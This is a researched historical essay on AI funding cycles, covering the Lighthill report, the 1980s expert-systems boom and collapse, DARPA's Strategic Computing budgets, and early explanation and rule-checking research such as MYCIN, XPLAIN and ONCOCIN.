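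### Lighthill's argument

In Britain, the Science Research Council made the funding decision. It was receiving more applications for AI research, and Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh wanted a DEC System 10, an expensive American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill for an outsider's view. Lighthill later charged the council for 39 days of work.

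In his report, Lighthill divided AI into three categories by purpose. Category A was advanced automation, machines that replace people in specific tasks such as reading print or working out the structure of a chemical. Category C was computer-based research on the central nervous system, such as models of how people see and remember. Category B lay between them, and the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". It covered programs and machines that imitated human abilities, such as stacking blocks or playing chess, without doing a useful job or explaining how the brain works.

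Lighthill then set a standard for each category. Work in A had to compete with ordinary engineering, which was doing well. A British company had used conventional control methods to build an automatic landing system for aircraft, and the regulator had certified it after demanding evidence that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. Work in C had to be useful to psychologists and biologists. Lighthill thought both categories had disappointed their early supporters but produced some respectable results. He also thought A belonged with engineering and C with biology, so the council could support them separately. Only a successful category B would justify treating AI as one field, and he valued B mainly for what it contributed to A and C.

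He argued that B contributed little because general methods kept failing. Programs did well only when their programmers had supplied a lot of knowledge about a particular problem. His best example was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out chemical structures from laboratory measurements. Its success depended on a very detailed study of chemistry, which would not help anyone build a robot or a translation program.

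Lighthill's main explanation for the failure of general methods was the combinatorial explosion, the very rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist who replied to him in the same volume, described it as a search along branching paths. If a program has n choices at each step and a solution takes r steps, then

number of paths = nʳ.

With 10 choices at each of 6 steps there are a million paths, and a computer that checks a million paths a second needs one second. With 12 steps it needs eleven and a half days, and with 20 steps about three million years. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time.

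Heuristics, the rules of thumb that Simon and Newell favoured, shrink the search. Cutting the choices at each step from 10 to 3 reduces the 12-step search to about half a second and the 20-step search to just under an hour. Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked but credited the people who supplied them, as with the chess programs.

One recent success, a program by Terry Winograd at MIT, seemed to count against Lighthill's argument. It could carry on a conversation in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill praised it in a postscript, but pointed out that it took a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider subject.

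He predicted that AI would split over the next 25 years. Categories A and C would join the fields they served, while B would lose prestige and then funding. He made no costed recommendations, but he was writing for the organisation that could cut B's funding in Britain.

### The replies

Sutherland replied that B should stand for basic research. Its aim was to find out what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not brains used them or industry wanted them. Robots were useful because they exposed problems that researchers would otherwise miss. Nobody had realised how messy real camera images were until programs had to deal with them. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test their theories of flight and which do not define the field of aerodynamics.

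McCarthy's (1974) *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* makes the same objection more bluntly. Lighthill's three categories left out what McCarthy considered the field's main scientific work, the study of information and problem solving independently of both applications and animals. McCarthy argued that a chess player has to look ahead whether it is made of neurons or transistors.

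McCarthy also rejected two of Lighthill's supporting points. AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and used heuristics to reduce it. The automatic landing system worked because it had radio signals and a straight, clear runway. Landing on an unprepared dirt strip, with cows and potholes to avoid, would need AI techniques, which McCarthy admitted were not ready.

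These replies expose a weakness in Lighthill's case. He defined category B as a bridge, which left it no purpose of its own, so his conclusion partly followed from his definition. A funding body could accept this objection and still ask what basic research had achieved. McCarthy himself answered that AI had been "only moderately successful". He complained that many researchers programmed a computer to do something new and then published the fact without explaining how the program worked or what they had learned from it.

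Sutherland wrote that Britain had little first-class basic AI research and that much of its work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories. He wanted the council to buy the American computer and to support able individuals for five to seven years, but he advised against immediately spending a large sum such as £1 million. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill. He thought "artificial intelligence" covered too many different activities for a sensible policy on it to be possible. Michie disputed Sutherland's low opinion of British work but left the defence to outsiders because he had founded the Edinburgh group. Nils Nilsson of SRI and ten other American researchers wrote to Flowers in May 1973.

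### Why the council asked for a report

In *What is science for?* (2020), the historian Jon Agar found from Lighthill's and Michie's papers that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, although it presented the report as independent. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council was worried about costs. Haigh, who cites Agar, goes further and writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

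Agar also found a reason for Lighthill's criticism of category B in his earlier career. Lighthill had run the Royal Aircraft Establishment and had long believed that the best research stayed close to practical problems. In 1966 he had co-written a minority report on Britain's fusion laboratory at Culham. Given his views, he was likely to be hard on category B whatever the council told him. His categories also closely resembled a picture Michie had drawn for the council in the 1960s, with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a question mark on the bridge between them.

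The council already had doubts about a particular laboratory when it chose Lighthill, whose principles made a critical review likely. His report is therefore poor evidence that an impartial expert found AI hopeless. His technical criticisms could still be right, and several of his critics accepted some of them.

### Was there a general winter?

Participation in AI grew during the 1970s, according to measures that Haigh collected for Communications of the ACM. SIGART's membership nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978, by which time one in eleven ACM members belonged to the group. The main international AI conference had nearly 1,000 registered participants in 1977, and American researchers founded a national AI association in 1979. These measures do not fit popular histories, which often join the events of the period into a single decline. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in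 a dark period for artificial intelligence*, for example, moves from the end of machine translation to the law of 1969 and says that things "only got worse from there".

Haigh suggests that the story of a winter came from the few laboratories that had held ARPA's most generous contracts. Their researchers were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. Many other universities were building up AI groups at the same time and had less to lose, because they had never received that kind of money.

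But his figures measure interest in AI, which can grow while budgets shrink. DARPA's largely undiminished payments to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford are more direct evidence about funding, but they cover only three laboratories. The National Research Council's table of federal AI spending starts in 1984, so it cannot show how the American total changed in the 1970s.

SRI did worse than those three. The Department of Defense responded to the Lighthill report by setting up its own panel, the American Study Group, which raised some of the same questions. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, where SRI had committed much of its effort. Accounts differ on how much of this was due to Lighthill. The sociologist James Fleck thought that the Lighthill report sharpened the focus of AI research, while the American researcher Saul Amarel said that "it didn't affect this country". DARPA was already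 asking for more practical results before the report appeared, so it might have made the same change anyway.

The loss was broader in Britain, where one council was the main funder and other sponsors could not easily replace it. An overview published with the online edition of the Lighthill report describes a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but nobody tried to start another major programme until a meeting in September 1982, which led to the AI part of the government's Alvey Programme. Lighthill denied that he had done lasting harm. In a 1982 letter to the council's chairman, which Agar quotes, he said that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by allowing the university to move Michie aside.

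| What lost support | Where | How long the loss lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | United States | About two decades for substantial government funding |
| Neural networks | Mainly the United States | From around 1969 until the revival of the 1980s |
| Speech understanding | DARPA | About eight years, from 1976 to 1984; IBM kept working on it |
| Robotics | DARPA, especially at SRI | From about 1974; DARPA announced a large self-driving vehicle project in 1983 |
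| AI in general | Britain | About nine years, from 1973 to 1982 |

Britain comes closest to a national funding collapse, though the evidence shows lost confidence and missing programmes and doesn't include a year-by-year budget. In the United States, some branches of AI lost their sponsors for eight to twenty years, while the three largest laboratories kept most of their money. An American researcher's chances in the 1970s therefore depended heavily on their branch of AI. Machine translation specialists had few places left to work, while researchers at Stanford or MIT could usually continue but had to write more reports.

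## The expert-systems boom and collapse, 1980 to 1993

Lighthill had faulted DENDRAL, Stanford's chemistry program, for depending on detailed knowledge of one subject. Edward Feigenbaum, who helped start the project, saw this as its strength. He and his students used the same approach for other subjects, and by the early 1980s AI had commercial customers for expert systems as well as government sponsors.

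### How an expert system works

An expert system has two main parts: a collection of rules about a subject, and an inference engine, a general program that works out which rules apply. A simplified system for checking computer orders might have three rules:

1. If the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller board.
2. If the order has more boards than the cabinet has slots, add an expansion cabinet.
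3. If the order has an expansion cabinet but no power supply for it, add a power supply.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and four boards, in a cabinet with four slots. At first only rule 1 applies, and the engine adds a controller. The controller is a fifth board, so rule 2 applies and the engine adds an expansion cabinet. Rule 3 then adds a power supply. No more rules apply, so the order is complete. Programmers call this forward chaining, because the engine starts from known facts and works towards a conclusion. The list of rules it used also serves as a simple explanation of the result, and some researchers developed this kind of explanation much further.

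The engine contained no facts about computers, so a company could use it for a different subject by replacing the rules. Feigenbaum's group removed the medical rules from MYCIN, the program for diagnosing blood infections, and called the remaining engine EMYCIN. Products of this kind were called shells. To fill a shell, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote some rules, ran them on test cases, and went back to the specialist when the answers were wrong. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional, as Thomas Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM.

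The same three rules show why these systems were brittle. Suppose the manufacturer releases a disk drive with a built-in controller. Rule 1 will still add a separate controller that the customer doesn't need, which may lead to an unnecessary cabinet and power supply. The program contains no information about what a controller is for, so it cannot detect the mistake. Someone has to add an exception to rule 1 and check that no other rule relied on the old version. According to the National Research Council, John McCarthy criticized real expert systems because a small change in knowledge or practice could make one obsolete.

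### XCON

The best-known commercial expert system, XCON (also called R1), did a job much like the one in the example. It checked and completed orders for the VAX computers of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC had tried and failed to write a conventional program for this, according to Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon*. DEC then invited John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon to write an AI system. XCON went into use in 1981, and by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy.

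Estimates of XCON's savings differ. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* and Middlesex University both give $25 million a year. The more famous figure of $40 million was DEC's claim for XCON and a related system together, although a textbook quoted by Muehlhauser credits all of it to XCON. DEC's figure is consistent with the $25 million estimate if the related system saved about $15 million.

XCON started with 480 rules and grew to more than 6,200, which drew on a database of about 20,000 parts. DEC estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of the product knowledge in the system changed each year, and Wright (1993) calls keeping the rules up to date XCON's most serious drawback. If half of the rules changed in a year, DEC had to revise about twelve every working day, and each revision could affect other rules. Developers also had increasing trouble making the rules run in the right order, according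 to a 1988 study by Bernd Neumann summarised in KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*. DEC eventually designed a new programming language to make XCON easier to maintain.

XCON was probably still a good investment. If each of the 59 people maintaining DEC's expert systems in 1989 cost $100,000 a year (an assumed figure), the total was about $6 million, far less than the claimed savings. Most companies had less to gain. According to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the chemical company DuPont saved an estimated $10 million a year from 100 expert systems, an average of $100,000 each. At the same assumed cost per person, an average system that needed one full-time specialist would have saved nothing overall.

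Many systems also automated only a small part of someone's job. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, gives the example of medical diagnosis, which takes up little of a doctor's working day. A program could diagnose well and still save a hospital little money.

### What the sponsors promised

Japan's government announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981 and ran it from 1982 to 1992. The project aimed to build parallel computers that could process knowledge using logic and converse with people in ordinary language. The announcement caused alarm in the United States because Japanese firms had already overtaken American ones in televisions and motorcycles.

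Feigenbaum did a lot to spread that alarm. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and the writer Pamela McCorduck presented the Japanese project as a major economic threat. Feigenbaum called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". He had also co-founded two American expert-system companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, so he stood to gain from such a programme. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, concludes that *The Fifth Generation* attracted money to AI but that its fears of Japanese superiority were unfounded.

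Britain began the Alvey programme in 1983, with money from government and industry. It covered knowledge-based systems, speech technology, software engineering and chip design. It also restored some of the support that British AI had lost after the Lighthill report. American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation.

DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing programme, announced in 1983, and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years. About 60 per cent of the money was for industry. Robert Kahn, who led DARPA's computing office, did not want to name specific applications in advance because he thought it was too uncertain how the technology would develop. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, was willing to, and Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* credits this with helping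 him sell the programme in Washington. He promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy a system for managing battles.

None of these products would have been high-level machine intelligence, since a vehicle that drove itself across country still couldn't have done most human jobs. DARPA later added a planning system for the Army, meant to cut the time needed to prepare a battle plan from three days to two hours. That was an ambitious target for a narrow task.

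Press coverage supports the same reading. Muehlhauser quotes a 1984 *Fortune* article that called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering, but said they would improve on human experts only in a few very specialised jobs. He found three individual HLMI forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three were based on extrapolating the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems.

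There were exceptions, and Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed. Some accounts of the Fifth Generation described its goal as computers capable of human intelligence. Doug Lenat's Cyc project, at the American consortium, tried to write down enough everyday knowledge for a program to learn the rest by reading. Lenat estimated this would take about 2,000 years of human work. But DEC and DuPont paid for programs that did particular jobs.

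### The 1984 panel

Some AI researchers were worried well before the market fell. At the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI", whose transcript he and his colleagues later published. He asked the audience to imagine a worst case in which, within five years, Strategic Computing collapsed, the Fifth Generation failed, and every start-up went under. Large companies would lose interest, nobody would be able to get money for AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He did not think this scenario, or even a milder version of it, was likely.

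Roger Schank, also from Yale, was the most pessimistic panellist. He thought the press was irrelevant but worried about large companies, which were setting up AI groups staffed by people with little training in the subject. He thought that when those groups disappointed their companies, company presidents would complain to senior defence officials and the government would cut research. He also thought researchers were abandoning science to build products. Someone from DARPA had told him the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on.

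Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA, expected some makers of AI computers and expert-system software to fail. He thought government funding would continue and probably grow, because the successes would make up for the failures. An audience member reminded him that DARPA had ended its speech programme in the 1970s. Ohlander put the chances of that happening again at "nil".

John McDermott, XCON's designer, doubted that disappointed customers would leave. He thought they would learn what the technology could do and adjust their expectations. An audience member then said he couldn't see any successful expert systems besides XCON. McDermott named several but admitted he didn't know how much money they saved.

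B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk", in which the boom would shrink but not collapse. He expected useful products to be about 10 per cent AI and 90 per cent other software. He worried most about the belief that a simple design could do anything given enough rules and a faster computer. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, said the public's fears about AI were as strong as its hopes, and urged researchers to take a position on AI's effects on jobs and privacy.

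| Drew McDermott's worst case for 1989 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses as autonomous vehicles "fail to roll" | The vehicle did drive, but DARPA dropped it in 1987; the programme lost its focus on AI and disappeared from the budget in 1993 |
| The Fifth Generation fails and Japan's government leaves computing | The project ran until 1992 and produced prototypes but no commercial products |
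| Every start-up fails | Many did, but the four best-known software firms lasted until at least the late 1990s |
| Large companies lose interest | Many gave up expert-system software; DEC kept its own systems running |
| Nobody can get money for AI | DARPA cut its AI and robotics budget by about a third |
| Researchers rename their projects | They did |

Only the renaming came fully true, so Haigh's claim that the disaster was happening "just as described" by the end of the decade is too strong. The renaming had begun even before the crash. A man from a large company told the 1984 audience that his group was already dropping the terms "AI" and "expert systems".

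Ohlander predicted the order of events best. The companies failed first, and government funding grew for another four years. He was wrong about what happened afterwards, although DARPA did continue to support speech research. Schank was right that companies would be disappointed, but DARPA's later cuts had documented causes other than complaints from company presidents.

### The market for Lisp machines

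Specialised hardware was the first part of the industry to fail. Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers. Two companies that grew out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold workstations designed to run it quickly, some of which cost more than $50,000.

Sun Microsystems and Apollo sold cheaper workstations to all kinds of engineers and had many more customers than the Lisp companies. Their general-purpose machines improved quickly, and programmers found ways to make Lisp run well on ordinary hardware. Dan Weinreb, a co-founder of Symbolics, wrote that these Lisp implementations were "not quite as good as ours, but good enough for most purposes", in a post quoted in Lemonodor's *Why Did Symbolics Fail?* (2007).

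The AI software companies then hurt the hardware companies further. Software customers wanted programs that worked with the computers they already owned, so firms such as Carnegie Group rewrote their products in C, which ran on almost any machine. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, called this a "body blow" to Symbolics, which cut 160 jobs, or 17 per cent of its workforce, which implies a staff of about 940. By May 1988 it had 640 employees and laid off another 225. It had lost $24.8 million in nine months on revenue of $65.2 million, according to newspaper figures that KubeDojo repeats.

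The decline of Lisp machines is weak evidence against AI itself, because buyers of Sun workstations could still run expert systems on them. The decline shows that Lisp machines had lost the advantage that justified their makers' prices.

### The software companies

Moving to cheaper computers did not save the software companies. Tech Monitor reported that Teknowledge lost $6.7 million in one quarter as sales fell 31 per cent to $3.8 million. It cut 60 of its 200 jobs and closed its direct sales operation. The company blamed falling revenue from expert-system tools, high spending on development and marketing, and competition that pushed down prices.

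Shells were hard to sell because they left the customer to collect and write the rules, which was the expensive part of an expert system. Senator argues that customers wanted complete systems for their own industries, with the knowledge already included. Companies that had bought a shell to replace scarce experts had to hire AI specialists to maintain it, and a shortage of those specialists had pushed up wages.

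Phillips interviewed more than twenty people connected with the industry and found many ordinary business mistakes. Academic founders had little management experience. Companies confused selling products with selling consulting, and were slow to notice that their customers were moving to personal computers. These mistakes could have ruined a company in any branch of software, so the companies' failures don't show how much was wrong with expert systems. XCON's maintenance problems are better evidence of flaws in the technology, because DEC had money, skilled staff and a system that worked.

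The four leading software firms declined slowly. Carnegie Group was sold in 1998 and Inference Corporation in 1999. Teknowledge closed between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019. Some newer companies did well, including Gensym, founded in 1986.

### DARPA changes direction

In December 1985 President Reagan signed a law requiring automatic spending cuts to balance the federal budget. The law led to DARPA's first cuts to Strategic Computing, which had little to do with disappointment in AI. *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the programme, describes how its 1986 allocation fell from a requested $142 million to $116 million, of which Congress reserved $12 million for a computing centre at Syracuse University. Carnegie Mellon got one experimental vehicle instead of five. But the AI part of the programme lost only $1.7 million of its $21.5 million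 that year, while funding for new computer designs dropped from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million.

Several of the promised systems were making progress. By 1987 the Navy routinely used an expert system to monitor the readiness of its ships in the Pacific. It did in 90 minutes what usually took the staff 15 hours. Another system went to sea on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearance, so they couldn't see the classified knowledge it contained and had to test it with false data.

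The self-driving vehicle also passed its obstacle-avoidance tests in 1987, yet DARPA abandoned it at the end of that year. The Army had shown less interest in the vehicle than in the battle-planning system, which it helped pay for and test. A research agency can more easily drop a project that has no future user. However, DARPA kept funding NavLab, a smaller vehicle project at Carnegie Mellon, and raised its budget.

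By then Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, was director of the computing office. In the autumn of 1987 he had replaced Saul Amarel, who had spent two years defending its funding. Schwartz believed that AI was possible but that its existing methods did not scale to harder problems. He said that more money would not produce the missing ideas, and compared the effort to rowing to the moon. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon showed him three years of measured progress in speech, vehicles and language, he replied that he "didn't see any new ideas".

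Schwartz preferred to spend a small budget on technologies that were already advancing quickly, and he thought parallel computers were the best example. He had helped design one. Like Lighthill, he came to the job with views that made his verdict on AI fairly predictable, though not necessarily wrong. He cut expert systems heavily but increased funding for speech recognition and started new work on neural networks and machine learning.

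In 1989 DARPA drafted but never released a plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing that treated machine intelligence as one kind of software instead of the programme's main goal. From 1990 a new programme in high-performance computing, which built very fast machines for problems such as weather modelling, attracted much more money from Congress. It took over the work on parallel computers but not most of the AI work. In 1993 Strategic Computing stopped being a separate item in DARPA's budget.

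The new priorities affected Pilot's Associate, the assistant for fighter pilots, although the project was going well. One of its two teams gave an excellent demonstration in March 1988. DARPA then told the Air Force to stop experimenting and produce something it could install in an existing aircraft. The engineers switched to safer, more conventional technology. Officials declared the final version a success in 1992, but an Air Force scientist on the project called it a failure, and no such system was in regular use by the end of the decade.

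### Federal funding before and after 1988

The table breaks down the National Research Council's figures for federal AI spending, in millions of dollars. The Strategic Computing row is the total with that programme minus the total without it.

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 63.1 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 86 |
| Applied research outside Strategic Computing | 12.5 | 31 | 54.5 | 79.5 | 73 |
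| Strategic Computing | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |
| Total | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |

In 1988, Symbolics laid off more than a third of its remaining staff, while federal AI funding reached $274 million. A forecaster who watched only government budgets would have missed the start of the collapse.

However, the total makes AI's position look better than it was. It counts all of Strategic Computing as AI research, including chips and parallel computers. Roland and Shiman put Strategic Computing's whole budget for 1987 at $102.3 million, of which $22.9 million went to its AI research programme, though some of Strategic Computing's applications also used AI. DARPA had also begun to cut back on basic AI research by 1988, when its spending fell from $44 million to $36 million, but an increase of $8.5 million from agencies outside the Department of Defense offset this in the total.

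The National Research Council's table ends in 1988. Later figures exist for parts of DARPA's budget, and all of them fell.

| DARPA budget | Earlier | Later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and robotics | $47 million in 1987 | Under $31 million in 1989 | At least 34% |
| Expert systems | $5.2 million in 1988 | $3 million by 1990 | 42% |
| Strategic Computing as a whole | $132 million in 1988 | Under $100 million in 1990 | At least 24% |
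| Basic research in information sciences | $35 million in 1991 | $22 million in 1996 | 37% |

These figures are not directly comparable with those in the federal table. The National Research Council reports $179.5 million of AI research at DARPA in 1987, almost four times the $47 million that Roland and Shiman give for AI and robotics at DARPA's computing office. The last row also includes subjects other than AI. It therefore remains uncertain how much total federal AI funding fell after 1988.

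The cuts at DARPA were severe but not permanent. Craig Fields, who became the agency's director in 1989, had pressed for some of them but later restored much of the basic AI research funding for 1991. By 1995 DARPA was spending roughly $60 million a year on an applied programme called Intelligent Systems and Software, which included AI and other work.

### Why commercial money did not prevent the collapse

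By the mid-1980s AI no longer depended mainly on government funding, as it had in the 1970s. Senator puts private investment at around $1 billion in 1985, more than six times the federal total for that year. This was not enough to protect the field, and commercial funders withdrew before the government did.

Much of that money was a bet on future sales. Venture investors funded start-ups that had few customers, and large companies funded AI groups that were still looking for something useful to do. Both could stop funding them as soon as results were disappointing, and few companies had a system as valuable as XCON to justify continuing.

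Many of AI's funders in 1985 also depended on one another, so private and public funding were less independent than they looked. Strategic Computing attracted industry investment and venture capital to AI, and the National Research Council describes the market for Lisp machines as clearly tied to the programme. Software companies bought these machines to develop products for them, so when they switched to ordinary workstations, Symbolics lost customers and partners at the same time.

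Expert systems remained in use. A review published in 1997 estimated that more than 12,000 were operating and that the North American market was worth about $250 million a year. That was enough to support some specialised software companies, but it was a quarter of what investors put into AI each year in the middle of the boom.

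## Safety-related research before and after the collapses

AI safety was not a separately funded field before 2000, so this section uses four kinds of related work as a proxy. Some researchers built expert systems that could explain their advice, and others wrote programs to find mistakes in the rules such systems used. Computer scientists, mostly outside AI, tried to prove mathematically that software met its specification. A group of computer professionals campaigned against military projects that they thought unsafe.

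This earlier work is an imperfect stand-in for today's safety research. Researchers in the 1980s wanted explanations so that doctors would trust a program and programmers could correct it, and few worried about a machine pursuing the wrong goal. The comparison is more useful for studying funding and careers than for studying methods.

### Warnings without a programme

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published the best-known early warning about learning machines in *Science* in 1960. He wrote that machines that learned, such as Arthur Samuel's draughts program, could outplay their makers, and he thought they might act too fast for people to step in. He therefore argued that people should be sure the purpose they gave a machine was the one they really wanted. Samuel replied in the same journal that a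 machine had no will of its own and only carried out its programmers' intentions.

I. J. Good attached a similar condition to his 1965 forecast of an ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but he did not explain how to make it docile.

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT was disturbed by how readily people confided in ELIZA, a simple program he had written to imitate a psychotherapist. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should keep some decisions for themselves even if computers became able to make them. He also questioned the purpose of DARPA-funded speech research, which he thought could help governments listen in on conversations. John McCarthy called the book "unreasonable".

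None of the three set up a research programme to act on his warning, so there was no programme for a funding cut to stop. Later safety researchers could read and quote their warnings, but the three left them no methods or trained students to build on.

### How an expert system explained its advice

Explanation research did have budgets and staff. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes how a doctor could ask MYCIN, the Stanford program for blood infections, why it was requesting a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. MYCIN answered from its record of the rules it was using. TEIRESIAS, its companion program, used the same record to help a specialist find and correct a faulty rule.

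MYCIN could display a rule but not justify it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a history and literature review written for DARPA, gives the example of a rule that linked living in California's San Joaquin Valley to fungal infection. The link exists because people there inhale a fungus from the soil, but MYCIN contained no information about that.

William Swartout worked on this problem at MIT, using a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. Too much digitalis increases the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening irregular heartbeat.

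The existing program, the Digitalis Advisor, reduced the dose by a quarter if the patient's blood calcium was above 10. If a doctor asked why it needed the calcium level, it replied that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium, one of the sensitivities it checked when starting therapy. The reply was accurate but left out why calcium matters. The programmers had known the reason but left it out because the program could run without it. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

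His solution was to have a computer write the advisory program and keep a record of its reasons. In simplified form, XPLAIN worked as follows:

1. It started with medical facts. Digitalis, low potassium and high calcium all increase automaticity, which can cause ventricular fibrillation.
2. It also had a general principle. If a drug and a patient's condition both contribute to the same danger, patients with that condition should get less of the drug.
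3. It searched the facts for conditions that fitted the principle, and found low potassium and high calcium.
4. It wrote an instruction to reduce the dose in each case, and stored the facts and the principle behind it.

When a doctor asked why the new program requested the potassium level, it gave the medical reason. Low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may cause fibrillation, so the program reduced the dose if potassium was low. If the doctor then asked about calcium, the program gave a shorter answer that noted the similarity to potassium.

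XPLAIN could not clear up users' misunderstandings of the program's questions. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows sometimes asked what these questions meant. One was unsure whether to describe a patient's kidney function as stable when it was abnormal but not changing.

### Explanation research after 1987

The National Library of Medicine, part of the US National Institutes of Health, helped pay for XPLAIN. Swartout then moved to the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, where he and his colleagues developed its successor, Explainable Expert Systems. DARPA funded that work through Strategic Computing, according to *Explanations in knowledge systems* (Swartout, Paris and Moore, 1991). The research had moved from a medical funder to DARPA, which would soon cut its funding for expert systems heavily.

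The new project also aimed to reduce the difficulty of maintaining expert systems, which was XCON's greatest weakness. In the project's final report, *Explainable Expert Systems*, Cécile Paris blames poor explanations and difficult maintenance on rules that mixed facts, methods and terminology without recording how the designer had combined them. The main prototype gave advice on improving programs in Lisp, the language whose specialised computers were losing their market.

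The project was still active about four years after DARPA changed direction in 1987, since its final report cites work from 1991. Existing contracts can delay the effect of a cut. *Knowledge-Based Systems Research*, by Feigenbaum, Engelmore and Rosenbloom, records a Navy contract for expert-system research at Stanford that ran from August 1986 to March 1990.

The researchers did not all stay together. The addresses in Moore and Paris (1991), *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, show that by August 1991 Johanna Moore was at the University of Pittsburgh, partly in a centre for research on learning, while Paris was still in California. William Clancey, who had turned MYCIN's rules into a teaching program at Stanford, joined the Institute for Research on Learning in 1987 and later worked at NASA, according to an Ontolog Forum biography.

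Education was a natural use for these skills, because a program that can explain its reasoning can also teach it. SHERLOCK was a tutoring program for technicians who repaired electronic circuits. After training on it, apprentices with three years' experience outperformed technicians with ten or more. Mueller and colleagues report an estimate that about 25 hours of this training was worth four years on the job.

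Elsewhere, publications on explanation became scarce. Mueller and colleagues describe an "Explainability Winter" from the early 1990s to the early 2010s, and attribute it to the decline of expert systems and wider doubts about AI. Some work continued on explaining programs that reasoned with probabilities or from past cases. Their count includes only papers they judged relevant. They give no annual budgets, so the fall in funding is less well documented than the fall in publications.

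The decline came despite users' interest in explanations. In a survey of the abilities that a medical program should have, doctors ranked explaining its decisions first out of 15 and never making an incorrect diagnosis fourteenth. But MYCIN was impractical for reasons that better explanations would not have fixed: hospital wards had no computer terminals, staff had to enter all the patient's data by hand, and a consultation took 20 minutes.

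### DARPA's return to explanation

In 2017 DARPA began a programme on explainable AI (XAI). By then the most successful AI systems were neural networks, which contain no hand-written rules. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the programme's aim as helping users understand these systems and trust them appropriately. The programme is a good test of whether the 1980s research had survived, because the same agency was again funding work on the same general problem.

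Some connection remained between research on explaining expert systems and later work on explainable AI. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper by Michael van Lent and colleagues. Mueller and colleagues list that paper among attempts to apply expert-system explanation to simulated agents. Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN more than thirty years earlier, co-wrote the review that DARPA commissioned.

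XPLAIN's method was of little direct use for neural networks, however. XPLAIN could give reasons because it had built the program from facts and principles that people had written down. A neural network's designers choose how it learns, but they do not write a medical reason for each of its millions of connections. Mueller and colleagues expected researchers to struggle to produce even the simple explanations that researchers in the early 1980s had found inadequate.

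Some of the older lessons still applied. An explanation has to suit what the user already knows, and it often has to show why the system rejected an alternative. Mueller and colleagues predicted that developers would have to relearn many of these lessons, and quoted a 2018 complaint that the new field had "largely forgotten" explanations based on a model of how the AI works. So the problem and some of the expertise survived, but DARPA had to build a new research programme with mostly new techniques.

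### Checking the rules

Other researchers tried to find bad rules before anyone relied on them. In 1982 Motoi Suwa, Carlisle Scott and Edward Shortliffe at Stanford described a checker for ONCOCIN, a program that advised on cancer treatment. Suppose that one rule delays treatment if the patient's white-cell count is low, and another forbids delay if the tumour is growing fast. With two yes-or-no conditions there are four kinds of patient:

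| White-cell count | Tumour | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Growing fast | Contradictory |
| Low | Not growing fast | Delay |
| Normal | Growing fast | Do not delay |
| Normal | Not growing fast | None |

The checker would report the first and last rows. The number of rows doubles with each new condition, so 20 conditions give more than a million. The Stanford checker kept its tables manageable by dividing the rules into groups, each covering one decision.

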